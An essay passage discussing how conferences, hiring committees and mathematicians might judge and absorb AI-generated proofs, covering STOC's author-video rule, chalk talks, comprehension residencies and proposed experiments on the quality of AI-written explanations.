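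STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video on the paper's main ideas and difficulties. AI may help with the slides, but an author must appear on screen and present. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, slightly more than the organizers had expected, compared with about 800 at each of the previous two conferences. If the 99 committee members divided the videos among themselves, each would watch about seven hours. Authors can spend much longer making one. Huiberts (2026), in *The STOC Video*, reports spending half a week on a carefully produced video for an earlier STOC paper, though the new rule accepts a simple recording.

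A video has a weakness, because an author can rehearse an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question. Hiring committees can question candidates directly. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a group of theory faculty who want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. They suggest a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a board. Chalk talks would be impractical for 1,665 papers, but a department can hold them for a shortlist.

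Tao would go further and refuse to publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even if software has verified it. This rule seems reasonable for journals, since it makes authors do some of the work that would otherwise fall to readers, but it would be too strict as a rule about what people may rely on. Mathematicians can already use the unproven Riemann hypothesis, and cryptographers would want to hear about a verified attack before anyone could explain it well.

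Neither rule helps when the author can't explain the proof and nobody else has time to. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, proposes "comprehension residencies", paid posts for mathematicians to study, simplify and explain major AI-generated proofs instead of proving new theorems. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, opposes any use of AI in mathematics, but suggests that if it becomes normal, anyone who demonstrates an author's understanding of a paper should be able to claim shared ownership of it. Weinreich admits this would take immense time, since explaining a whole paper to a skeptical audience can fill a graduate course.

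### If AI writes the explanations

This effort may be unnecessary if AI can soon explain its own results well. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games paper and got one. Moshkovitz used OpenAI's Astra to gather claims scattered across the original paper. Tao expects AI's mathematical writing to improve considerably, and he used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian counterexample and check some of his calculations.

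Experts would still need time to read better explanations. Suppose a field produces ten major proofs a year and experts need 100 hours to absorb each one, for a total of 1,000 hours. If AI cuts the time per proof to ten hours but the field produces 200 proofs, the total rises to 2,000 hours. Experts would have to choose which proofs to study, and could leave the others as verified facts until somebody needed them.

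Weinreich raises a different problem, that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves. On this view, Tao learned more by writing his explanation than anyone will by reading it. This has some support from the students who let an AI write their code and then understood it less well. But Weinreich also dismisses Tao's post as a report of AI-generated thoughts, which Tao's own account of how he used the chatbot doesn't establish.

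An experiment could test how good AI explanations are. Mathematicians from a neighboring field would receive the same AI-generated proof with an explanation by an AI, an explanation by an expert, or no explanation. A fourth group would write their own. A week later, everyone would try to find a gap planted in the proof, identify which step fails without a certain assumption, and extend the result to a new case. Their opinions of the writing would count for little. If the people who read the AI's explanation did as well as those who read the expert's, human experts would no longer be needed for exposition. If they also did as well as those who wrote their own, Weinreich's argument would lose much of its force.

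Evidence about the later stages would have to come from what mathematicians do with a result. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports Tao's observation that AI solutions often lead to fewer seminars, collaborations and newcomers than solutions normally do. It also quotes Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos and wrote that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". If AI explanations solve that problem, AI solutions should lead to as many seminars and newcomers as solutions normally do.

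Governments would need a test closer to the lattice case. They could give one panel of cryptographers the full papers on several past attacks and another panel only an AI's explanations of them, then compare their judgments about which systems were in danger. The test would require attacks whose consequences are now known but which are unfamiliar to the panels.
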